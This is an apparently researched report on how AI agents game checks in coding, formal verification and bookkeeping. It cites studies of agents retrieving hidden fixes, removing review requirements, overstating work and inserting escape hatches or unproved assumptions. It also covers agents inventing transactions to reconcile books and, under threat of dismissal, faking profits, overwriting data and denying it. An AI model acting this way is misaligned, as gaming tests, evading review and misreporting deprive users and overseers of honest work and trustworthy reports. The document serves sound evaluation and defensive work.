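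When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, or about 14 tasks in every 100. If 63% of the earlier successes used a retrieved fix, that is about 55 tasks in every 100. Assuming the other successes were unaffected, the model could have solved about 41 of those 55 without looking up the answer, so retrieving a fix is poor evidence that an agent couldn't have written one.

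It is also weak evidence of deliberate cheating, since Jain reports no rule against looking. The audit mainly shows that the benchmark score mixes two abilities. A few runs gave clearer evidence of cheating. In one, the agent obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the error message they checked for.

Transluce had an AI judge apply detailed rules to 8,600 coding sessions between agents and real users. Some sessions came from Transluce's own staff, and the rest came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers. A second model then challenged every finding of severe misconduct. Of the public sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening or avoiding a review, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating what it had done.

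In one severe case, an agent removed the requirement that another person approve changes, merged its own work, and then restored the requirement. In a milder case, an agent listed a link on a web page as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The rules classify such cases as severe only if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, and they exclude honest misunderstandings.

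The 1.9% figure is not a reliable general rate. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of avoiding review, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. Many other sessions had no review to avoid. Users gave different models different work, so the study can't rank the models. It also missed some cases because the judge had difficulty spotting omissions, such as a required check that the agent never ran.

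The website Reward Hacking in the Wild collects complaints from GitHub, Hacker News and other public sites. Its *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking and 45 (1.2%) as test tampering. The site describes the incidents as "Reports, not verified events".

The collection has a strong selection bias because it includes only problems that someone noticed and chose to post on one of these sites. A deleted database is hard to miss, but a program that passes its tests by cheating may go unnoticed for months, so reward hacking is probably underrepresented compared with destructive mistakes. Nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from. The collection is useful for finding kinds of failure to test for, but the 6.0% is a share of complaints and doesn't measure how often agents cheat.

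### Do abler models cheat more?

Cheating rates varied widely between models in the most recent comparison, which the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Gray Swan tested each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

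Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A difference of a few points between two models can therefore come from a single scenario, but a score of 62.8% requires cheating in at least 16 of the 25. The test also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free disk space deleted a file that another team was using, which is a serious breach but has little to do with passing a check.

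The leading models did well on this test, but other studies differ on whether greater ability reduces cheating, partly because they count different things.

| Study | What it counts | Pattern among abler models | How skill affects the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes on impossible tasks | More cheating, except among Claude models | Raises it, because failed attempts don't count |
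| Jain | Score lost when known fixes are blocked | Larger loss for newer Claude models, but not for GPT models | Skill at searching raises it, and skill at solving lowers it |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and held-out scores | Smaller gap | Lowers it, because honest mistakes count |
| Gabor and colleagues | Cheating on a fixed set of solvable problems | Less cheating among Anthropic's reasoning models | Lowers it, because the agent is stuck less often |
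| AISI | Attempts to break the rules | No clear trend | Less direct, because failed attempts count too |

Suppose two models each try to cheat on half of the impossible tasks. If one succeeds in 90% of its attempts and the other in 30%, their cheating rates in *ImpossibleBench* will be 45% and 15%, even though they try equally often. Greater coding skill instead shrinks the gap that Zhao and colleagues measured in SpecBench, because more skilled models make fewer honest mistakes.

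AISI's measure avoids both problems by counting attempts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 475 runs each. Those differences are small enough to be chance. However, Rogero cites METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on software tasks than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup.

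Ability isn't the only reason models cheat. In Thaman's study, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved similar shares of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but o3 took shortcuts in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 took none. AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models, and a later version of *ImpossibleBench* draws a similar conclusion from the different ways that models from different companies cheat.

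A falling cheating rate on a fixed benchmark may also be misleading. Gabor and colleagues warn that newer models may cheat as often as older ones, but only on tasks harder than those in the benchmark. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks it can solve honestly about half the time, count failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones, and use the same tools and instructions throughout, but none of these studies does all three.

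### How training reinforces successful cheating

Rewarding an agent in training for passing a test it can cheat teaches it to cheat. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 10% of its attempts, and shortcuts always pass while honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 10 shortcuts and 18 honest solutions earn the reward, so shortcuts make up 36% of the rewarded attempts. If the next version of the agent takes shortcuts at that rate, and the process repeats, the share rises to 74% in the second round and 93% in the third. Each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by five, because a shortcut is five times as likely to pass as an honest attempt.

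Real training changes a model in the same direction, but more gradually. The digit-copying experiment by Moya and colleagues is the clearest demonstration, because the researchers controlled the flaw in the check and knew every right answer. However, it used a small model and an artificial task.

In the strongest experiment on coding, from Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks with tools. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased other bad behaviour, including deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation could therefore have concluded that the problem was gone.

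Rogero also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 conflicting information about what the user wanted and what the grader would reward. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grader.

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models is weaker evidence. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both started from the same base model, and R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. But their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap.

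Anthropic tested a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is allowed. If the model then cheats, the reward reinforces following an instruction instead of breaking one. Rogero reports that this reduced the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour, though researchers don't fully understand why and have found gaps in the protection. The method doesn't make the tests harder to cheat, so the developer still has to find and fix the flaws the model exploits.

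## Judging code that passes a type checker or a proof checker

An agent can pass a unit test by storing the expected answer, because the test covers only one input. Type checkers and proof checkers establish a property for every input, which is much stronger evidence, but only about that property. A type usually describes only the kinds of values a function takes and returns, and a proof covers only what the specification states.

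### What a type rules out

Suppose one dollar buys €0.90, and an agent writes this function in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types:

function toEuros(amount: number): number { return amount / 0.90 }

The function should convert dollars to euros by multiplying by 0.90, but it divides instead, so it turns $100 into €111.11 rather than €90. The type checker accepts it because it takes a number and returns a number, as declared. The checker would also accept a function that always returned zero, or a call that supplied an amount in yen.

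Developers can define separate types for dollars and euros. Wherever the program uses these types, the checker rejects code that adds dollars to euros, passes yen to toEuros or returns the dollar amount as if it were euros. The division error remains, because the arithmetic produces a plain number that the function has to label as euros, and the checker accepts the label without checking the arithmetic. A separate type for the exchange rate could catch the division error, but the checker would still accept a rate of 0.09 typed in place of 0.90.

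### How much enforcing types helps

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) made it nearly impossible for models to write code that fails the type check. Each time a model proposed a token, a small piece of text, the researchers' software checked whether the program could still be completed without a type error. If it couldn't, the software discarded the token and the model picked another. In one program, a model was passing a number to parseInt, which accepts only text. The software blocked this but allowed the model to add ".toString()", which first turns the number into text.

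The researchers tested this with six open-weight models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. When the models wrote or translated programs, compile errors fell by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed the unit tests rose much less, by 3.5% for new programs and 5.0% for translations (both relative to the original share). It rose by 37% when the models were asked to repair programs that did not compile, because all of those programs had an error that the compiler could detect.

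The gain on new programs was small because most wrong programs already compiled. Without the constraint, the six models wrote 3,816 HumanEval programs. About 1,624 of these failed the tests, but only 292 failed to compile. The compiler therefore accepted about 82% of the wrong programs.

In the HumanEval programs, compile errors of all kinds accounted for only 18% of failures. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) treats a share of compile errors as if it were a share of all failures. It cites a finding that 94% of compile errors in AI-written code are type errors, which matches the figure from Mündler and colleagues, and then asks readers to imagine that "94% of your failures went away".

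Types may help more in larger programs, which have more parts that must fit together, and in languages with stricter compilers. Mündler and colleagues cite compile error rates of 18% to 39% for three stronger models of the time on difficult Rust tasks.

### Escape hatches

An agent whose code fails the type check can correct the code or bypass the check. TypeScript offers several ways to bypass it:

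- The catch-all type "any" lets a value go almost anywhere without checking.
- A cast declares that a value has a particular type.
- A non-null assertion declares that a value is not missing.
- A suppression comment, such as @ts-ignore, hides errors on the next line.

In the currency example, the agent could write `return amount as any`. The function would compile and turn $100 into €100. Features like this also have legitimate uses, such as handling external data whose type is unknown until the program runs.

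*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compares how often agents and people use type constructs such as "any". It covers 545 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by agents and 269 by people, all involving types. Agents added "any" an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. Agents also used more casts and non-null assertions.

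The ninefold difference is an unreliable estimate of how much more readily agents bypass the checker. Lee and colleagues counted uses per pull request, not per line, so the agents' figure would be higher if their pull requests were longer. Agents also used about twice as many different advanced type features as people, including safe ones, so their changes may have contained more type code. The reported effect size (Cohen's d of 0.32) implies a large standard deviation, about six additions per pull request, so a minority of pull requests probably account for much of the average. Results also varied by agent, with Cursor adding 2.46 uses of "any" for each one it removed and GitHub Copilot removing more than it added.

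To compare how often agents and people use escape hatches, a study would need to give both the same tasks and count escape hatches per line of code, including suppression comments. No study appears to have done this yet. A team can still protect its own code by having the guard list every new escape hatch in a change and require a reason for each.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Formal verification can check far more than an ordinary type checker can. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, check a program against a specification. Its preconditions describe the inputs that the program must handle, and its postconditions describe what must be true of the output. If the checker accepts the proof, the program meets the postconditions for every input that satisfies the preconditions. However, the specification may not express what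 its author intended.

Whether the specification is right matters more now that AI can write the proofs. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,006 competitive programming problems in Rust. In May 2026 the best model wrote correct code for 97.51% of them, adequate specifications for 57.16% and accepted proofs for only 13.82%. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October, agents using Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems then in the collection. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The two results are not directly comparable, because the later agents wrote their proofs in Lean and could revise them after an error. But they were given the specifications, and a proof checker cannot check whether a specification is the right one.

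A very weak specification can look reasonable. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the input is 5, 3, 7. The table shows which outputs four possible postconditions accept.

| Postcondition | Accepted outputs | A useless program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on | Always return 0 |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | 7, 8, 9 and so on | Return the largest number plus one |
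| The result is in the list | 3, 5 or 7 | Return the first number |
| Both of the previous two | 7 | None |

The example in the first row comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026). The checker would correctly accept "always return 0" because it meets this postcondition for every list. The sorting specification that accepted an empty list had the same weakness.

If no input satisfies a specification's precondition, any program meets the specification, because there are no inputs on which the program could fail. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write specifications, gives no reward for "requires false", which is such a precondition.

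### How often specifications are too weak

A high acceptance rate from a proof checker can be very weak evidence that programs are correct. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes a program in Dafny, and software checks it and translates it into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they found that Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 HumanEval programs (99.1%), but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had proved basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops, but not that the answer was right.

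Most of those programs passed HumanEval's basic tests anyway, because the problems were easy for the model. On LiveCodeBench, the researchers could run 9,448 of the programs that Dafny had accepted, and about 38% of those failed the tests. The model probably omitted the postconditions more because of its instructions than to evade the checker, since the example program in the prompt had none either.

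Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which requires every part of a program to have a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. Of 1,080 fully verified solutions to one set of Rust problems, 124 (11.5%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) for VeriContest problems. These failures could come from weak specifications, errors in the translation to Rust, or errors in the tests, and the study does not separate the causes.

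Of 1,316 VeriContest solutions that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed checks that compared their specifications with the intended behaviour. The other programs may well be correct, but a proof against an inadequate specification is poor evidence of that.

Expert review reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. After experts had reviewed VeriContest's specifications, Xie and colleagues checked deliberately wrong outputs against the postconditions and found 60 that were incomplete. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. Its postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

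Two other benchmarks found weak specifications at similar rates. *A benchmark for vericoding* inspected five random successes for each language and source of problems. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI reviewer flagged 14 of 250 specifications (5.6%) as not matching the original problem, and the researchers corrected them. These are shares of specifications, not of wrong programs, because an agent can write a correct program even when the specification allows a useless one.

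Training a model to pass the checker makes weak specifications more harmful. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a small model mainly for programs that Dafny accepted, with a little credit for code that only compiled. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But Tan read some of the programs and found one that passed the Cowbell Packing problem by returning 0, because the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0.

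In another case, the specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. That program is correct and would satisfy a user, though it teaches the model little about programming. Tan examined logged outputs for only five problems, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts. After Tan removed unfaithful, revealing and trivial specifications, a new run reached a reward of only 24.7%. The remaining problems were also harder, which accounts for some of the difference.

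*Re:Form* (2025), on training models to write Dafny specifications, examined 115 failures. The specification was weaker than the reference in 60 cases and trivial in four, and Dafny could not verify the program in the other 51. A filter for trivial conditions like "ensures true", which every output satisfies, would therefore have missed most of the inadequate specifications.

Mutation testing works better, with the proof checker in place of the unit tests. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) applied it to 794 real Dafny programs. They examined some of the surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code examined.

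### Added assumptions and altered programs

A proof can also pass because it assumes what it was supposed to prove. Proof languages have commands for assuming a statement without proving it, because people often develop a proof in stages and fill in the gaps later. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) gives an example in Verus, where a function should report whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model wrote a correct loop that returned false if it found a number that was too large, but then added a line telling Verus to assume that all the numbers were below the threshold.

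Verus accepted the program without proving the important part. With that line in place, it would also have accepted a loop that skipped the last number.

Some models change the program to make it easier to prove. In *DafnyPro* (2026), a model that was supposed to add only proof annotations changed a variable's starting value from a + 1 to a, so the proof was about a different program.

The evaluation software has to check for these changes explicitly. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) reports that the scripts for DafnyBench, an earlier benchmark, let solutions weaken the theorem or add unproved assumptions. MINIF2F-DAFNY's own validator requires the preconditions to match the original exactly but allows extra postconditions, since proving more than the task requires does no harm. Verus's "--no-cheating" option rejects commands that skip a proof.

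None of these sources measures how often models add assumptions when nothing stops them. The table lists ways to detect each defect and what those methods can still miss.

| Defect | Automatic check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Added assumption | Compare the list of unproved statements before and after the agent's work | An assumption that was already there |
| Altered program or specification | Compare the protected text with the original | A specification that was weak from the start |
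| Missing postcondition | Require each part of the program to have one | A postcondition that is always true |
| Weak postcondition | Run it on wrong outputs, or plant faults in the program | Errors that nobody thought to plant |

The check that Vempaty and colleagues use for a missing postcondition takes less than a hundredth of a second for each part of a program, but it also rejects some meaningful postconditions because they don't refer to the separate specification. Running postconditions on wrong outputs is more informative but doesn't always work. The tool that Xie and colleagues built for this could convert 85% of their postconditions into runnable programs, and people had to review the rest.

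### Reading a verified program

Anyone judging a verified program should start by listing everything the checker accepted without proof. This includes assumptions, functions whose bodies it skipped, and any software that translated the program before or after the check.

Serbanuta and colleagues accepted a VeriContest proof only if the agent had left the theorem unchanged and Lean reported no assumptions beyond its three standard axioms. They then checked every proof again in a fresh copy of the project.

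Their proofs were about Lean translations of the Rust programs, so they also had to check the translations. They ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched the original program's. Tests could validate 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications. AI agents reviewed another 169 individually, but only a sample of 40 from a further 178. The reviewers found no errors. By the 3 ÷ n rule, though, a random sample of 40 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of about 7% among the 178.

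The next step is to read the specification before the code, because a plausible program can make a reader overlook a gap in the specification. The reader can try trivial outputs against each postcondition, as in the sorting example, and should check that each precondition allows the inputs the program will receive.

Missing requirements, like the account ownership rule in Farchi's banking example, are the hardest to notice. Listing what the program must never do helps find them.

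The checker has already verified the proof, so a reviewer can skip it and read the specification, which takes much less work than reading the whole file. In VeriContest, the longest proof has 1,769 lines and the longest specification has 220.

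## Judging books kept by AI agents

Whether an entry in the books is right depends on what the business bought, sold or owed, so a reviewer has no specification to read, unlike with a verified program. AI agents now usually produce entries that balance, but they often choose the wrong account. When Khattab and colleagues asked 12 models to record crypto transactions in September 2026, fewer than 5% of attempts had a wrong amount, but 55% used a different account from the one in the organization's own records.

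Most of the known failures look like honest mistakes, but researchers have also caught agents falsifying figures, mostly in experiments that pressured them to show good results. The same invariant checks can miss both the mistakes and the falsified figures.

### Which checks reach outside the ledger

A bookkeeping agent's work normally has to satisfy four kinds of identity.

| Identity | Evidence from outside the books | A false record that passes |
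|---|---|---|
| Debits equal credits in every entry | None | A repair debited to Equipment |
| Assets equal liabilities plus equity | None | An invented sale on credit |
| The financial statements agree with one another | None, unless someone else supplied last year's balances | The same invented sale, carried through every statement |
| Ledger cash equals bank cash | The bank statement | A real payment in the wrong account |

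Checking that the balance sheet balances often adds nothing to checking that each entry does. If the opening balances are in balance and every entry balances, any balance sheet that software totals from the ledger will balance too. The check is more useful when the agent writes the balance sheet itself, since it may make addition errors.

The statements must agree with one another in several places. The usual cash flow statement starts with net income and must end with the same cash as the balance sheet. Each period's opening balances must match the previous period's closing balances. This last rule can preserve a mistake. If an agent records a $40,000 repair as equipment in January, February's opening balances must contain the same error to pass the check.

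Only the bank comparison necessarily uses someone else's records, and even that leaves some room for invention. The ledger and the bank can properly differ for a few days, so bookkeepers adjust for payments in transit:

bank balance + deposits in transit − uncleared payments = ledger cash

Suppose the bank shows $50,000 and the ledger shows $52,400. An agent that lists a $2,400 deposit in transit will pass a check that the two balances reconcile, whether or not the deposit exists. A further check can catch a false deposit by looking for it on the next bank statement. It should also match individual payments, because two totals can agree by chance or be made to agree.

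### A year of real monthly closes

The test closest to ordinary bookkeeping is AccountingBench, from the research company Penrose. It gave models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books each month by recording the transactions and reconciling the accounts. Penrose compared the results with those of a certified public accountant.

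The strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Errors then built up until the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

The models consistently passed the reconciliation checks despite these errors. Penrose writes that models could make the totals agree by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", even though their instructions explicitly prohibited this. The passage is quoted on frontpage, a site that republishes discussions from the forum Hacker News.

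An agent that invents a transaction after being told not to has falsified the books. An agent that uses an unrelated transaction is harder to judge, because it may have matched it by mistake. The 15% figure also includes ordinary errors. Public Accountant reports that models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before understanding the source data, then struggled to correct them. AccountingBench therefore shows that manipulation occurred, but not how much of the error it caused.

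The test covered one company and models from 2025, so the 15% is a poor guide to what a current agent would do elsewhere. The way the errors grew is more useful, because a one-month trial would have made the best models look almost as accurate as the accountant. A business testing an agent should therefore let it close the books for several months in a row before trusting it.

### Right amount, wrong account

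Choosing the right account is hard partly because there are so many. In the crypto tasks from Khattab and colleagues, the typical organization's list had 569 accounts. Models often chose a general account when the wallet names or earlier transactions indicated a more specific one. Of the 2,328 attempts with a wrong account, 2,141 had the right number of lines, so the usual mistake was using one account in place of another.

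Only 45% of the 4,248 attempts met every accounting criterion. Nearly all the entries balanced, so a guard that checked only the balance would have accepted most of the faulty ones. Retrying would not have solved the problem, because on average a model failed all three attempts on half of the tasks.

Some of these disagreements may not be accounting errors. The answer key was the organization's own postings, which nobody had independently audited. A different account could be reasonable under another company's conventions, though it would still cause trouble in this organization's books.

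The results also suggest that other income and expenses need more review than fees. Models averaged 87.5% of the marks on fees, where the transaction largely determines the account, but only 67.5% on other income and expenses. A business could reasonably let an agent post routine fees before letting it classify income.

A useless entry can earn a high average mark. To test their scoring, Khattab and colleagues replaced every amount in the correct entries with 999.99. The entries still balanced, and most earned 85% or 90% of the marks because the amount was only one of six criteria. They failed under a separate rule that rejected any entry with a serious error.

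Digits, an accounting software company, tested 19 general-purpose models on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses, according to Public Accountant. None of the models classified more than 70% of the transactions correctly. Digits had a commercial interest in the result and reported that its own system did better.

The problem was much worse in an earlier generation of small models. In *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages*, Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues (2025) asked five such models to invent a business event that would change a company's liquidity, then record it in Beancount, a text format for bookkeeping. Beancount's compiler rejects entries that don't balance or that use an unknown account.

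Of 300 sampled entries, 57 (19%) compiled, and 32 of those 57 (56%) were wrong when a person checked them. Among the entries that compiled, 17 of Mistral's 23 were wrong, compared with 7 of Llama 3's 16. These errors are not evidence of manipulation, because the models wrote their entries without seeing the compiler's output. The study is now mainly of historical interest.

### Consistent balance sheets that are wrong

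The test by Tumpati and colleagues runs from source documents to a finished balance sheet. They generated 710 bundles of documents for imaginary businesses, using scenarios and accounting policies written by people. The documents were consistent in 480 bundles and contained a deliberate contradiction in the other 230.

For each consistent bundle, the researchers compared the right answer with both the balance sheet the model reported and the one that software produced by replaying the model's journal entries.

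| Model | Reported sheet exactly right | Replayed sheet exactly right | Entries submitted, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

Comparing the two sheets would expose many of DeepSeek Chat's errors. Its replayed sheet was right far more often than its reported one, so the two must have disagreed on at least 40% of the bundles.

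The same comparison would probably catch much less from GPT-5. Tumpati and colleagues describe that model as "comparatively self-consistent", yet more than half of its balance sheets were wrong. The two averages show that a model can be far more consistent than it is accurate, though they don't prove that GPT-5's sheets agreed in every case. The comparison looks least useful for GPT-5, whose reported sheets were the most accurate in the group.

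Grok-4.3 has a small gap for a different reason. It submitted only 40% of the expected entries, and a balance sheet can agree with an incomplete ledger. A guard could list every document that no entry mentions, for a person to review. Some documents rightly produce no entry, so the list would contain false alarms.

That guard would also need reliable citations. In a smaller set of 143 bundles, 52% of the Gemini 3 Flash entries that had the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger citation instructions reduced that rate by only 1.4 percentage points, but showing the model only the relevant documents reduced it by 26.4. This suggests that the model was confusing similar documents, not ignoring its instructions or hiding anything.

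Wrong citations don't break any accounting identity, but they make the books much harder to audit. A reviewer who follows the citation from a correct entry may find an invoice for something else, and then has to search the rest of the bundle for the right document.

Accuracy also fell sharply on harder bundles. Gemini 3 Flash's reported sheets were right 95% of the time on the simplest bundles and 2% on the hardest, which combined problems such as foreign currency, leases and deferred tax. A test on simple invoices would give little evidence of how an agent handles such problems.

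### The cost of ledger feedback

Telling models how their reported sheets differed from their entries made the sheets more accurate but made the models worse at flagging contradictory bundles of documents. The gain was measured on 120 consistent bundles and the loss on only 23 contradictory ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly flagged 12 fewer bundles, Qwen four fewer and Gemini three fewer. Claude's loss is too large to dismiss, but the sizes of the losses are very uncertain.

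In one bundle of contradictory documents, an invoice charges no sales tax because the customer has an exemption certificate. The certificate has expired, and another document gives the California tax rate as 8.25%. An agent that records the invoice as written will produce books that balance, so feedback about the balance sheet gives it no reason to recheck the certificate.

Without feedback, the six models found some contradictions much more easily than others. In 98% of attempts, they correctly identified a bank statement whose closing balance conflicted with its transactions. They identified unsupported claims for recoverable tax in 23% of attempts, and tax charged under the wrong jurisdiction's rules in 37%. Arithmetic conflicts weren't always easy to find, though. The models identified only 60% of invoices whose totals didn't add up.

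Whether feedback is worthwhile depends on how common contradictions are and how much harm they cause. With a gain of 30 points on consistent documents and Claude's loss of 52 points on contradictory ones, feedback helps overall if fewer than about 37% of bundles contain a contradiction, assuming both kinds of error are equally harmful. If missing a contradiction is ten times as harmful as a wrong balance sheet, that limit falls to about 5%.

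A safer design might check the documents for contradictions first and prevent the agent from removing flags while it revises the balance sheet, so that a person has to clear them. This would help only with flags that disappear during revision, and it needs testing.

### Scores on professional accounting tasks

Newer models still make many mistakes on realistic work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks from the month-end accounts of ten fictional companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and an average of 14 marking criteria for each. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria.

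Complete success was much rarer. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right in all eight of its attempts, and on 58% of the tasks, no model fully succeeded in any attempt. One reason is that the developers chose companies whose tasks three strong models had scored poorly on, so these are not failure rates for typical accounting work.

Marking errors also affect the complete-success rate more than the average. The AI judge marked as unmet 2.6% of the criteria that experts said an answer had met. If such errors were independent, a perfect answer with 14 criteria would fail at least one of them about 30% of the time, and eight perfect answers would all pass only about 5% of the time. The errors probably cluster on ambiguous criteria, which would reduce this effect. Still, the 56.4% average is more reliable than the 2.6% complete-success rate.

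In one example, a careful reconciliation missed the main error. A law firm pays some costs for its clients and recovers them later, so it should record those payments as an asset. The task was to compare the firm's list of these advances with its general ledger and look for costs recorded in the wrong place.

Muse Spark 1.1 found that the list and the ledger both showed zero. It also confirmed that related figures matched the client trust account, the firm's case-management software and a settlement. It concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment.

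However, the firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers as an expense. They belonged with the client advances, so both profit and assets were $23,500 too low. The list and the ledger agreed because both left the fees out, not because the agent forced the figures to match. The agent had retrieved the bills but never opened the document that explained how to treat them. Benchek and colleagues classify this mainly as incomplete information gathering, followed by a reasoning error.

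Among 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models, reasoning errors were the main cause of the low score in 59% to 79%, depending on the model. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Releasing the money moves it from one category of the charity's funds to another, so the totals don't change.

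In seven attempts, a model worked out a correct result and then dropped or contradicted it. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* gives the example of a model that finds a discrepancy early but leaves it out of the final journal entry. A reviewer can look for this by comparing the agent's working notes with what it posted.

Scores are much higher on shorter questions. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that the best model still misses about one task in six. The company's test has 101 questions, including 13 multiple-choice questions on accounting knowledge. If the questions are treated as a random sample, a score of five in six has a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 89%, so small differences between leading models could be due to chance.

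DualEntry covers classification, journal entries, bank reconciliation and month-end work in separate categories. A business should look at the category closest to the work it plans to delegate, because a model can do well on accounting knowledge and still fail at reconciling a bank account.

### Why planted inconsistencies can't stand in for false books

A model that is good at finding broken accounting identities may be bad at finding false accounts that satisfy them. Panda's benchmark tests the first ability, since it defines an error as a violation of at least one accounting constraint. Statements that satisfy all the constraints therefore count as clean.

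Suppose a company invents $50 million of sales on credit. Ignoring tax, the false statements would change as follows:

| Statement | False changes |
|---|---|
| Income statement | Revenue +$50 million, net income +$50 million |
| Balance sheet | Receivables +$50 million, retained earnings +$50 million |
| Cash flow statement | Net income +$50 million, adjustment for higher receivables −$50 million, cash unchanged |

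Every constraint still holds, so these statements are clean under the benchmark's definition, and a model that called them false would be marked as raising a false alarm.

The way Panda plants errors also leaves out this kind of falsehood. Each faulty set of statements has one altered figure, but an invented sale has to change several figures together. A perfect score would therefore not show whether a model can find invented sales.

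The benchmark is still useful for measuring false alarms. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements, which would make it useless as a guard. One model flagged none of the 43 clean statements and found all 62 planted errors. When the figures were rounded, as they are in published accounts, the same model found 79% of the errors.

An ordinary program can test exact identities with little compute and give the same answer every time. The main reason to add a model is to look for problems that the identities miss, and testing how well it does this requires evidence about the underlying transactions. *AuditBench* is a step toward such a test because it pairs real financial tables with synthetic transaction data. A builder could go further by changing several figures so that the identities still hold, leaving the invoices and contracts as they were, and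 measuring how often the model detects the conflict.

### Agents that falsify results under pressure

Proving manipulation requires evidence that the agent could have reported the right figure and chose not to. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. In the study, four models from 2025 had to calculate a company's annual profit from its data files and report it to the board. The instructions warned that consecutive losses would lead to the agent's dismissal, and made clear that its work might not be fully monitored.

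The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. Each model went through the five years five times. All 40 reports for the profitable years were accurate, but 31 of the 60 reports for the loss-making years contained a fake profit. The other 29 were accurate, so no honest mistakes confused the result.

The agents also overwrote the raw data 23 times. A guard that recalculates profit from the same files would miss this, since the altered data would match the false report. A copy of the data that the agent can't change would expose the difference. When the researchers asked about the changes, three of the four models denied making them, even when shown evidence.

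The experiment shows that these models can falsify accounts, but not how often agents do so at work. The threat of dismissal and the hint about weak monitoring strongly encouraged falsification, and the 60 reports came from only 20 runs.

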